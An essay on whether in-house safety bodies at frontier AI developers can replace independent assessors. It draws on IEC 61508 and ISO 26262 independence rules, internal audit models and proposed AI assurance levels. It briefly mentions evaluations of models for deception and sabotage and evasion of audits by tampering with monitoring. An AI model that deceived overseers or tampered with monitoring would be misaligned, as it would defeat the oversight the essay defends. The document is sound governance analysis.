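# In-house safety oversight at frontier AI developers as a substitute for independent assessment

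## What IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 mean by an independent assessor

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each decides for itself whether a new model is safe enough to release, following its safety framework, a published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks such as help with building biological weapons. These companies have also set up in-house bodies to check these decisions. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out its framework, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. OpenAI has a safety advisory group and, above it, a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release.

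If an in-house body like these may do the work of an independent assessor, a developer with the right internal structure needs no outside judgement before it releases a model. Otherwise, someone from outside must also examine the evidence, though the internal structure can still be useful.

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants and electronic brakes for cars have also had to decide whether in-house safety assessment is enough, and two of their standards contain explicit rules on it. The current edition of IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2010), covers electrical and electronic safety systems in general, and committees use it as a base for industry-specific standards. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Both standards call for a great deal of independence for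 the worst harms, but neither strictly requires an outside firm.

### Functional safety and its grades

Both standards deal with functional safety, which Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026), a Norwegian university text, defines as the safety that active systems achieve when they respond to a hazardous situation. For example, a reactor might have a pressure sensor and a controller that reads it and shuts a valve when the pressure gets too high. A firewall around the reactor also makes the plant safer, but it isn't part of functional safety because it doesn't sense or do anything.

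Under IEC 61508, engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, based on the hazard and how much risk the function must remove. For a function that acts only on demand, SIL 1 allows a failure rate between one in ten and one in a hundred demands, and SIL 4 allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. ISO 26262, which covers cars, uses Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers derive an ASIL from the severity of the possible injury, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, and how well the driver could still control it. Under either standard, a higher grade means more testing, more paperwork, and an assessor who is more independent of the people who did the work.

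### Managing, assessing and releasing

Managing safety, assessing it and authorising release are separate jobs. They are easy to confuse, particularly in a company where one committee does some of each.

The safety manager plans which analyses and tests the project needs, when they happen and who is responsible for them. This person belongs to the project and is accountable for getting the safety work done.

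The assessor does none of the safety work and judges its result. Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1, in the late draft of the first edition (IEC, 1997), requires a company to appoint one or more people to judge the functional safety achieved. The company must let them talk to everyone involved and see all relevant information and equipment. They must carry out an assessment before the hazard is present, which for a plant means before start-up. They also check whether the company acted on the recommendations of the previous assessment. At the end they recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

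The assessor makes a recommendation, and whoever holds release authority decides whether the product or model may be used or sold. The car industry divides the roles in the same way. According to ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electrical manufacturers' association, the assessor recommends acceptance only when convinced that the project has met all the objectives of ISO 26262. In process plants, owners keep final responsibility for every phase of the work, whatever they delegate, according to *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page from Yokogawa, which makes plant control systems. A body that both assesses a model and signs its release therefore combines two separate roles, and afterwards has to defend the release as its own decision.

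ISO 26262 also separates assessment from two narrower checks. A reviewer checks a single document, such as the safety plan, against the standard's requirements. An auditor checks whether the company followed the processes it had promised to follow. 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)* explains that reviews and audits do not evaluate how good the safety measures are; only the functional safety assessment evaluates whether the finished system is safe. In these terms, a report confirming that a frontier developer kept to its own safety framework is an audit, and the developer could pass it even if the framework was too weak for the model.

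Lundteigen estimates that assessing an ordinary industrial project takes one or two people a few days of preparation and a visit of a day or two, with spot checks of the main documents instead of a full reading. Assessors can work that fast because they start from checklists of settled requirements. No such checklist exists for frontier models, so assessing them takes more time and skill than assessing an ordinary industrial project.

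### How much distance IEC 61508 requires

Part 4 of IEC 61508 defines three kinds of independent assessor. An independent person is separate from the activities under assessment and has no direct responsibility for them. An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for those activities. An independent organisation is separate from the responsible organisations in its management and other resources.

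IEC sets out which kind a project needs in two tables, one by SIL and one by how bad the consequences of a failure would be. The marks in the two tables are identical, so a single grid can show both:

| Minimum level of independence | SIL 1, or minor injury | SIL 2, or serious permanent injury or one death | SIL 3, or death of several people | SIL 4, or very many people killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
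| Independent person | X | X1 | Y | Y |
| Independent department | – | X2 | X1 | Y |
| Independent organisation | – | – | X2 | X |

X marks the minimum level, Y marks an insufficient level, and a dash means no recommendation either way. Where a column holds both X1 and X2, only one applies, depending on the project's circumstances.

The SIL table governs the design and building of the electronic safety system. The consequence table governs the earlier phases of hazard analysis and setting safety requirements, and the later phases of installation, operation, modification and decommissioning. A company can therefore work out who should assess its hazard analysis without a SIL, knowing only how many people a failure could hurt.

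IEC lists five factors that push the choice from X1 to X2:

- lack of experience with a similar design
- greater complexity
- greater novelty of the design
- greater novelty of the technology
- lack of standardised design features

Yokogawa describes the stricter option as preferable, so a SIL 3 system "can" have an assessor from an independent department, but an independent organisation would be better. The 1997 draft goes further and makes the laxer option "not recommended" once the factors point to the stricter one. If a system has several safety functions, the highest SIL among them determines the level for the assessment.

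The draft is also less strict than its table looks. It uses HR ("highly recommended") where the 2010 edition has X, and NR ("not recommended") where that edition has Y. Even for the worst harms, a company can go below the recommended level if it writes down its reasons.

The clause numbers have moved between editions. The draft has the rules at 8.2.12 to 8.2.14, while Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) places the tables at 8.2.18. The numbers will probably move again in the third edition, which IEC is finishing. IEC (2026) lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition adds an annex on levels of independence for "functional safety assurance activities", a wider category than the assessment alone.

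### The four levels of ISO 26262

ISO 26262 puts its rules on independence in Part 2, on safety management. The 2018 edition has four levels, and the functional safety assessment uses three of them:

| Level | Who carries out the check | ASIL at which the assessment needs it |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | The check is advisable; if the company does it, someone other than the author | B |
| I1 | Someone other than the author | none |
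| I2 | Someone from another team, who does not report to the same direct superior | C |
| I3 | Someone independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority | D |

At ASIL A the standard asks for no functional safety assessment. I1 comes into play for reviews of single documents.

I3 is the highest level of independence that ISO 26262 requires, and it applies to systems such as steering and braking, where a fault can kill. According to 42how's account, which is a machine translation from Chinese and renders release authority as "publishing rights", the assessor at I3 comes from a different department or organisation. A car maker can therefore assess its own brakes at I3, provided that the assessor and the brake team have different managers, that the brake team does not control the assessor's budget or staff, and that the brake team cannot release the product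 on its own authority.

### When an internal body counts as an independent organisation

IEC 61508 calls for an independent organisation for the most severe harms, which seems stricter, but a note to the same clause relaxes much of this requirement. Under the note, companies with internal organisations that are skilled in risk assessment and safety-related systems, and separate from the main developers in management and other resources, "may be able to use their own resources" to meet the requirement. The row for independent organisations in both tables refers the reader to this note. IEC's 2005 FAQ text, which Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* reproduces, repeats the note almost word for word in answer to whether the required independence implies certification by a third party.

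The note also covers the opposite case. A small company may have nobody who is both competent and uninvolved, so it may have to use an outside assessor even where the table requires only an independent person.

Professional assessors tend to read the tables more strictly. Intertek holds that at higher SILs the assessment should be independent of the development organisation, and warns that internal governance is unlikely to be enough for higher-risk claims. Yokogawa writes that only an independent organisation can assess a SIL 4 system, and does not mention the note. Both firms sell assessments, which is a reason to discount their reading a little. Lundteigen, writing for students, reports that an external company "often" carries out the assessment, which describes common practice, not a rule. On the text alone, the permissive reading is better.

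How permissive it is depends on what separate management means. In any company, all lines of reporting meet at the chief executive if nowhere lower. If a shared chief executive were enough to disqualify an assessor, the note would permit nothing at all, and the same goes for the word "department" in I3. So the standards must accept lines that meet somewhere. They do not fix how high up the meeting point has to be, or what happens when the person at that point badly wants the product released. (Corporate accounting lives with both arrangements at once: internal auditors who report past management to the board, and an outside auditor whom the law requires.)

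A second gap, which may be the more serious one for frontier developers, is that IEC 61508 does not appoint anyone to decide whether an internal body is separate enough. The assessment plan has to state the assessors' level of independence, but the assessors themselves and the project's safety managers approve the plan, and both groups can be company employees. In the process and car industries, a customer, certifier or regulator will usually ask to see the plan, and ZVEI notes that car makers scrutinise their suppliers' safety work very thoroughly. The note on internal organisations developed among companies that were under this kind of outside scrutiny.

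### A worked example

Suppose a model gives an attacker technical help he could not have got elsewhere, and the attack kills sixty people. Who should have assessed the developer's hazard analysis?

The consequence table applies to the hazard analysis, so the required level of independence depends on the consequence category. IEC gives only typical descriptions, such as "death to several people" for category C and "very many people killed" for category D. It asks each industry to define the categories according to its own good practice, and the AI industry has no agreed definition. Sixty deaths seems to fall in category D, which requires at least an independent organisation, not just an independent person or department.

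A developer could object that sixty is "several" and choose column C. That column allows either an independent department (X1) or an independent organisation (X2), depending on five factors. Complexity and the novelty of the technology both point to X2. So does the lack of standardisation, since large neural networks don't have standardised design features as pressure valves do. The developer can argue that it has experience with similar designs, since each model resembles the one before it, although a new model can still have abilities the earlier one lacked. At least four of the five factors favour X2 if the design counts as novel along with the technology. An independent department is then insufficient, and the assessor must again be an independent organisation.

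The result changes only if the harm is much smaller. For a single death, the column lists an independent person or an independent department, and the same factors lead to the department. One careful colleague from the same department would still not be enough.

ISO 26262 does not distinguish a hazard that could kill one person from one that could kill many, because its highest severity class covers life-threatening and fatal injuries regardless of number. The highest rating it can assign is ASIL D, which requires assessor independence at level I3.

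A developer whose models could contribute to dozens of deaths therefore needs an independent organisation as its assessor, and its in-house body qualifies only if it meets the conditions in the note.

### Whether the standards fit AI models at all

Many functional safety engineers would reject applying IEC 61508 to AI before reaching the question of assessor independence. Lundteigen states that the 2010 edition does not permit the use of AI, and gives several reasons. Training data specifies an AI system's behaviour only implicitly, so there is no exact specification to check it against. Engineers cannot review its code line by line as they would conventional software. It is too complex to verify fully, and it may behave unpredictably if its training data was incomplete.

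The third edition of IEC 61508 will cover some AI software. Under the draft scope, which appears in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the standard covers a first class of AI software as it stands and a second class with extra requirements from a separate specification. For a third class, software that known methods cannot yet make trustworthy enough, it covers only the hardware on which the software runs. A large language model most plausibly belongs in the third class.

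These rules also fit frontier models poorly in a way that no new edition will fix. They all concern AI as part of a safety system, such as the controller that shuts a valve, whereas a frontier model is usually the source of the hazard, like a reactor. It has no single function with a target failure rate, and so no SIL. Much of the harm that worries people would also come from deliberate misuse. IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malevolent action in the hazard analysis but sets no further requirements for it.

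These objections are sound against assigning a safety integrity level (SIL) to a chatbot. They have much less force against the rules on independence, which don't require failure rates or a specification. The consequence table depends only on the number of people a failure could hurt. Under the list of factors, a technology being too new and too complex for existing methods is a reason to require a more independent assessor.

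Lundteigen recalls that in the 1980s many engineers doubted whether programmable controllers belonged in safety systems, because software was harder to inspect than relays, could hide faults for years and was too easy to change. The industry spent years working out how to use the controllers safely, and the first edition of IEC 61508 came out in 1998. AI may not follow the same course, but the functional safety field has responded to opaque technology by requiring more checking, by more independent people, and has never left that checking to the developer alone.

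### The four-part test

Under the IEC note, an in-house assessor needs skill, separate management and separate resources. Under I3 in ISO 26262, the assessor needs separate management, resources and release authority. Together, the standards give four conditions for judging each in-house body at a frontier developer.

1. Separate management. The assessors do not report to the people who build the model or answer for its launch, and the two lines of reporting meet as high up as possible, preferably above the chief executive.
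2. Separate resources. The assessors have their own staff, budget and access to the model and its test results, and the development side cannot cut any of these when an assessment goes badly.
3. Separate release authority. The people who built the model cannot release it on their own decision, and they cannot set the assessors' recommendation aside.
4. Competence. The assessors can judge the evidence themselves instead of taking the developers' word for what it means. An outside firm does not pass this condition automatically either: ZVEI points out that the car industry has no qualification scheme for safety assessors and goes by experience and reputation.

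## The case for relying on separation inside the company

A developer can claim that an in-house body far enough removed from the model builders does everything an outside assessor would do, and so can replace one. IEC 61508 makes a similar allowance for internal organisations with their own management and resources. A more modest claim is that in-house bodies are the best check available until there are enough capable outside assessors.

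The claim that internal oversight can replace independent assessment is easier to find in company practice than in print. A developer acts on it when it releases a model on the approval of its own committee alone. Even Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who has argued at length for internal audit at AI companies, does not defend it. His *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) argues that outside auditors cannot replace internal ones, because they may lack context, may not get sensitive information and see only a snapshot. A year later he added that managers can capture internal auditors, which makes outside assurance "an important complement".

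Anthropic clearly holds the modest claim. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and treats outside review of Risk Reports as an experiment.

The case for internal separation starts from a trade-off described in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026). Outside auditors may lack access to critical data, while internal auditors may have conflicts of interest. Internal separation is meant to keep the access and remove the conflict, usually through the three lines of defence model.

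### The three lines of defence

The model probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s, and it spread quickly after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who had heard of the model said their organisation followed it.

The first line is the people who make the product and manage the risks it creates. Schuett puts an AI company's research leads and product managers in this line, reporting to the executive in charge of research or technology. They test the model for dangerous abilities, train it to behave better and restrict who can use it.

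The second line is the risk management team and the legal and compliance team. They give the first line expertise it lacks, and they monitor and challenge its work, though they are still part of management. A chief risk officer usually leads the risk team and reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two lines and neither builds the product nor manages its risks. Its head, the chief audit executive, reports directly to the board, usually through an audit committee. External auditors and regulators are outside all three lines.

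Suppose researchers test whether a new model helps people make a pathogen, and conclude that it helps little. The risk team asks whether the testers tried hard enough and whether the pass mark makes sense. Internal audit asks whether the company's process for choosing and running such tests would have caught the ability if the model had it. The chief risk officer then reports the size of the risk to the board, and the chief audit executive advises the board on how far to trust that report.

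The board needs this second source of information because most of its members work part-time and depend on the executives, who may tell them what they want to hear.

There is little evidence that the model works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. For example, a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. But the sample was small, and the survey measured perceptions of risk.

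Critics also point to the model's record in banking. Arndorfer and Minto, whom Schuett discusses, argue that risk teams sit too close to the people making the profits and often lack the skill to challenge them. They proposed a fourth line for financial institutions, made up of external auditors and supervisory authorities. Their proposal never became as popular as the original model, but it is significant that they turned to outsiders to repair an internal structure.

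### Internal audit at an AI developer

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes what the third line would do at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. By internal audit he means a specific team that reports to the board, not any audit by employees.

The people who build a model often run the tests on it during training, and they have strong incentives to release it. Internal auditors could look for tests that nobody ran and challenge convenient interpretations of the results. They could sit in on meetings and interview staff to find out whether the company follows the intent of its safety framework or only meets its formal requirements. They could hire an outside team to try to breach the company's security. An engineer who thinks a manager is hiding a problem could report it to the auditors without taking sensitive information outside the company.

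Schuett acknowledges that internal audit has limits. It can delay a release by weeks or months, though he thinks some delays would also be good for the developer. Managers find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. The results depend on the auditors, and few people know both AI and auditing. He also thinks companies should not be left to "grade their own homework", and he expects that regulation will eventually be necessary.

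Even a very good internal audit team would do a different job from a functional safety assessor, who judges one particular system before it goes into use. Internal auditors assess whether the company manages its risks well. They follow a board-approved plan, typically covering the next twelve months, and choose what to examine according to risk. A company could pass its internal audit in March and release a dangerous model in June without any auditor having examined it.

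Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, go some way towards closing this gap. They divide the work into three levels:

| Level of audit | What the auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who decides, who can object, how concerns reach the board | Slowly | Low |
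| System | Access controls, monitoring, incident response | Moderately | Medium |
| Model | Tests for dangerous abilities, reliability of safeguards | Quickly | High |

Only the model-level audit resembles a functional safety assessment, and it is also the most expensive. Governance audits are cheap, but a company can pass one while its technical controls fail. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company, which had documented risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but had not patched known weaknesses in its software. A developer that sets up internal audit is likely to begin with governance audits, which least resemble the assessment they would replace.

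On paper, internal audit still does well against the four conditions drawn from the engineering standards. Its head reports to the board, above the chief executive, and its staff have no part in building or releasing the model. It is weaker on competence. It is also weak on acting on bad findings, because the auditors can only inform the board, which may do nothing. But it comes closer than any other in-house arrangement to the separate internal organisation that IEC 61508 accepts.

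### The power to stop a release

A developer may ignore an outside assessor's report, but someone inside the company can hold a model back the same day. OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee, along with the full board, "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed" (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). A board can also replace a chief executive who keeps putting profit ahead of safety, which a hired assessor cannot do.

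All of this is true, and it is a good argument for having a veto inside the company. But it isn't an argument against outside assessment, because the standards keep release authority separate from assessment. A committee could hold the veto and rely on an outsider's report in deciding when to use it. OpenAI seems to have had something like this in mind, since the same announcement promised more independent testing of its systems.

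A body with a veto also cannot use it until it has the relevant information. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and trust have to approve it only when a major part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' models pose risks anyway.

### Seeing the work as it happens

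A model can be dangerous before it is finished, because employees use unreleased models and thieves may steal them. An outside assessor who arrives shortly before launch misses this period. Internal auditors are there throughout, know how the teams work and can check whether the teams fixed the problems found in earlier audits.

The pace of AI development strengthens the case for in-house oversight. Gomez and colleagues put major model releases at roughly one every 110 days, so findings from a yearly visit go out of date. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people used its model but still directed the operations. By November, it reported a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work.

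Insiders can also see better evidence. Organisation charts and written policies show only what a company intends. Auditors need interviews and incident records to learn what staff do under pressure, and they need logs, test results and sometimes the model itself to learn whether the technical safeguards work. Developers are most reluctant to share these materials with outsiders. When METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's analysis of whether its models might sabotage the company's work, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about detailed assumptions and did not inspect the underlying sensitive evidence.

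Security is the best argument for replacing outsiders, because part of it holds no matter how good the outsiders are. A stolen copy of a dangerous model could cause enormous harm, and every extra person with access makes theft a little easier. It may be right to restrict a few materials to employees, above all the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

However, most of the evidence is not that sensitive, and developers can share the rest by giving assessors a secure room, a limited number of queries or a fixed period of access. OpenAI did this when it gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, limited access to the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. Insiders have a better view because they have more access, and a developer can grant much of that access by contract to someone it doesn't employ.

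Being close to the work also has a drawback. A developer will probably recruit its internal auditors from its own technical and safety teams, which have the expertise, so the auditors may end up checking safeguards they helped design. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period. They prefer a mixed arrangement, in which an internal chief audit executive runs the programme and brings in outside specialists, but only employees handle the most sensitive material.

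### Directors with a duty to the mission

Another argument concerns directors' motives. In a for-profit company set up as a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. If the law can also bind them to put the mission first, they have no reason to approve a dangerous model, and the conflict of interest that makes people want an outside assessor would be gone, or at least much smaller.

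A duty to weigh a purpose is weaker than a duty to put it first, so the wording matters. But even the strongest duty only sets directors' priorities, and they still need a way to find out whether the model is safe. Schuett gives the example of OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information and even lied to them, though Schuett cautions against taking such reports at face value. Several of them had to resign after an outcry inside and outside the company. The board had the power to remove Altman, but by these accounts it could not rely on what he told it.

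Conscientious directors have more reason to want a report from someone the executives don't control. The legal duty is worth having, but it makes an independent assessment more useful to the board rather than replacing it.

### Too few outside assessors

The modest claim rests mostly on the scarcity of established outside reviewers and procedures. Anthropic writes that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for outside review of its Risk Reports. It says it will work towards regular public reviews, but it commits to a full review only when a report meets two conditions. First, the report covers a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or one whose automation of research has dramatically accelerated AI progress. Second, the published version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The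 trust can also request a review at any time. About once a year, a third party checks only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, which is an audit in the terms of ISO 26262.

The premise is largely correct. METR and Apollo test particular model abilities, and other groups test skill at cyberattacks, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence of assurance covering a developer's internal controls as a whole or its compliance with its own safety framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside auditors with deep access to non-public information, but the industry still has to build most of the profession it describes.

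In-house assessors are scarce too. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On internal audit, seven developers scored zero, including OpenAI, and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. Scores for outside audit and review were higher. G42, of Abu Dhabi, scored 90%, Anthropic 75% and OpenAI 50%, although much of that review was narrow. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may have auditors whom its framework doesn't mention, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Still, anyone who calls internal separation the best check available today should first show that the company has built it.

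Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, reply that even if outside reviewers are lacking, Anthropic could help to create them, since a commitment to work with such organisations would credibly signal demand. In the meantime, they write, the company "will effectively be grading its own homework". Their argument seems right, because developers are the obvious customers for this kind of review, and if each waits for a mature profession before hiring anyone, the profession will not mature.

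A company can also start with outside checks and bring them in-house later. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018, moved to a mixture of outsourced and in-house work, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. AI developers would find this harder because they don't have experienced audit firms to draw on, as Monzo did.

Commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make someone responsible for assurance and to report the results to the board, but it leaves them free to choose who does the work. ASIS's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, a summary from an association of security professionals, lists internal and third-party auditors among those who share responsibility, each qualified by "if available".

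Anthropic writes that the best way to put its industry-wide safety recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. That makes its present reliance on in-house judgement a stopgap, which needs something to end it. Unless the trust asks for outside review sooner, the policy's only firm trigger is a heavily redacted report on a model that can do the work of Anthropic's researchers or has sharply accelerated AI progress. An outside reviewer's first full assignment might then be the hardest model anyone has had to assess.

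## The case for requiring assessors from outside the company

Anthropic's policy favours third-party judgement for the industry as a whole, so it already accepts much of the case for requiring outside assessment. Supporters of a requirement think the public shouldn't wait until developers feel ready. They argue that in-house bodies have weaknesses that reorganising can't remove, and that most companies won't accept outside assessment until a law or a large customer makes them.

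### What an organisation chart cannot fix

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and both left it when he returned a few days later. In a May 2024 essay in *The Economist*, *AI firms mustn't govern themselves*, they concluded that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit and called on governments to regulate. OpenAI had been a favourable case for self-governance, because a non-profit board controlled the company and its directors owed their duty to the mission, not to investors.

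The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. After a law firm reviewed it, OpenAI announced in March 2024 that concerns about product safety had not caused it. But Toner and McCauley's point about power doesn't depend on why the board acted. The directors had the formal right to remove the chief executive, and employees and investors had enough leverage to undo the decision within days.

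Most in-house assessors have less protection than those directors did. Executives hire them, set their pay and can usually reassign or dismiss them. A board can take over those decisions, as it does for a chief audit executive, but then the assessor depends on directors who answer to whoever elects them. An outside firm can lose a contract over an unwelcome report, but it keeps its other clients, and the people who wrote the report still have jobs.

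In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee now at the research institute AVERI, and his co-authors describe two weaknesses of self-assessment. The more familiar one is that safety teams come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

Groupthink would also weaken in-house assessment, even if everyone were honest. People in close-knit teams tend to keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. A separate reporting line protects an assessor from a manager's pressure but does much less about shared assumptions, because the developer has probably recruited the assessor from the same small field as the team being assessed, or from a neighboring team.

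For these reasons, Brundage and his co-authors conclude that internal audit cannot provide credible assurance on its own, however independent it is of the product teams. This contradicts the note in IEC 61508 that lets a sufficiently separate internal organisation count as an independent one. Some of the co-authors have an interest in the matter because they work at organisations that could carry out the audits they recommend, such as METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions.

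The best evidence for requiring outside assessors comes from government testing. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers had missed, which the developers then fixed. It is unclear from these cases how many of those problems the developers' own testers would have caught a little later.

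*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence from research on auditing in other fields. Employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit, and they sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they had not reported to senior management. An in-house auditor could produce the first effect just as well, but the second is harder to reproduce inside the company because employees have to trust that the auditor won't pass their complaints to the boss. Schuett, who made the case for internal audit, is a co-author, so the cases for internal audit and outside review are less opposed than they look.

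### Who has to believe the result

The case for outside assessors is strongest when the assessment has to convince people who do not work at the company. Publishing more information helps only up to a point, because some details of how a model could help build a weapon should stay secret and most readers couldn't interpret the rest. Someone therefore has to examine the confidential evidence on the public's behalf, and a company's own committee is badly placed to do that, even when its judgement is right.

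A developer's safety claims also need to convince its competitors. Some safety frameworks, including those of Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what rival companies have already released. If developers relax safeguards because they believe their rivals have done so, they are relying on facts they cannot check. Homewood and colleagues argue that published outside reviews would supply those facts and ease the pressure to release untested models.

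An auditor who works for several developers can also compare their safeguards and pass on good methods. An in-house team can't do this, however independent it is within the company, so this argument for outside assessors holds even if every developer acts in good faith. But the benefit depends on developers taking part, and if only the careful ones pay for audits, the careless ones avoid the expense. This is the main reason to make audits compulsory.

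### How deep an audit goes

Outside assessments can vary widely in rigour. Homewood and colleagues describe a minimalist version in which one of the Big Four accounting firms reads the company's organisation chart and public documents, and the company announces that a review took place but delays nothing. In their comprehensive version, the firm and technical specialists examine the company's systems as well as its paperwork every twelve months, and the company holds back certain actions until it complies in key areas.

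Both versions are compliance reviews, which check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues distinguish them from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risk and so are much closer to a functional safety assessment.

Brundage and his co-authors grade audits by how much the auditor sees and how much he has to take on trust. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with costs that they call very uncertain:

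| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What can still escape | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model through a programming interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Parts of the model's inner workings; samples of logs; decision records; past incidents; staff from several departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
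| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything about every model, and any decision or process the auditor chooses | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

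If a developer claims that its model gives little help with cyberattacks, an auditor at AAL-1 could report that three weeks of testing found no evidence against the claim. At AAL-2, the auditor could repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that managers had followed the release procedure. At AAL-3, the auditor would also know whether the company had trained another, more dangerous model without disclosing it.

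In January 2026, Brundage and his co-authors recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside assessors continuing, employee-like access. These embedded evaluators could become a step towards AAL-3.

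Under IEC 61508, assessors always have full access, and how independent they must be depends on the grade, whereas under the AAL scheme all auditors come from outside the company, and higher levels mainly give them more access.

An AAL-1 auditor has the independence that IEC requires for the worst harms but lacks the access it requires for the mildest. A good internal audit team may have the access but lack the independence. AAL-1 auditors and ordinary functional safety assessors both rely on spot checks, but the assessors can look further when a check turns up something odd. An auditor gets an unrestricted right to do that only at AAL-3.

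The independence requirements also get stricter at higher AALs. An AAL-1 auditor only has to disclose conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods for people who move between the auditor and the developer, and limits how much an audit firm can earn from one client. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. This last rule is stricter than anything in IEC's table, which separates the assessor's resources from the developer's but does not specify who pays the assessor.

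By the standards' reasoning, a model that could contribute to dozens of deaths needs an assessor who is independent of the developer and has full access. The lowest AAL that provides both is AAL-3, which did not exist in January 2026. Requiring outside assessment today would mean accepting something weaker at first, so the case for it depends on AAL-1 and AAL-2 being worth having.

### Captured, slow or poorly informed

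Outside assessors can lose their independence too. Developers usually choose and pay their assessors. They also negotiate confidential contracts case by case, which lets them influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor may publish. An assessor who hopes for another contract, or just continued access, has some of the same reasons to be lenient as an employee.

Brundage and his co-authors accept most of this objection. They think banning payments that depend on the result isn't enough, and they wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without the money coming through the companies being audited. Other industries consider an auditor's independence doubtful once a single client supplies 10% or 15% of its fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist auditor could hardly stay under that limit.

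Many of the people qualified to audit AI developers also own shares in one. The proposal would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. A new body, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

The risk that auditors will be captured by the companies they assess is a good reason to regulate auditors, but a poor one for preferring in-house bodies, which depend on the same company for everything. Capture does reduce the advantage of using outside assessors. An audit firm with a single client and no one checking its work might be no more independent in practice than a well-protected internal team.

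The objection about speed is harder to answer. An AAL-2 audit takes months, by which time the developer may have released another major model, and a change to a model's tools or filters can make an audit's conclusions out of date within days. Brundage and his co-authors propose that auditors examine governance once or twice a year, review each major release or incident when it happens, and leave the fastest-changing parts to automated monitoring. Only the monitoring would fully keep pace, and it needs standing access, which developers have been slowest to give.

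Outside assessors may also examine the wrong thing. They can confirm that a company's best-known model has good safeguards but miss an internal research model with fewer, or find the public service secure while the model's weights are stored with poor protection. Insiders know where such weaknesses are likely to be, though they may not disclose them.

Homewood and colleagues add that employees may censor themselves in front of a reviewer, and that an inaccurate review can create a false sense of security. They also cite 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Without a matching count for employees, the figure doesn't show that outsiders are the greater danger.

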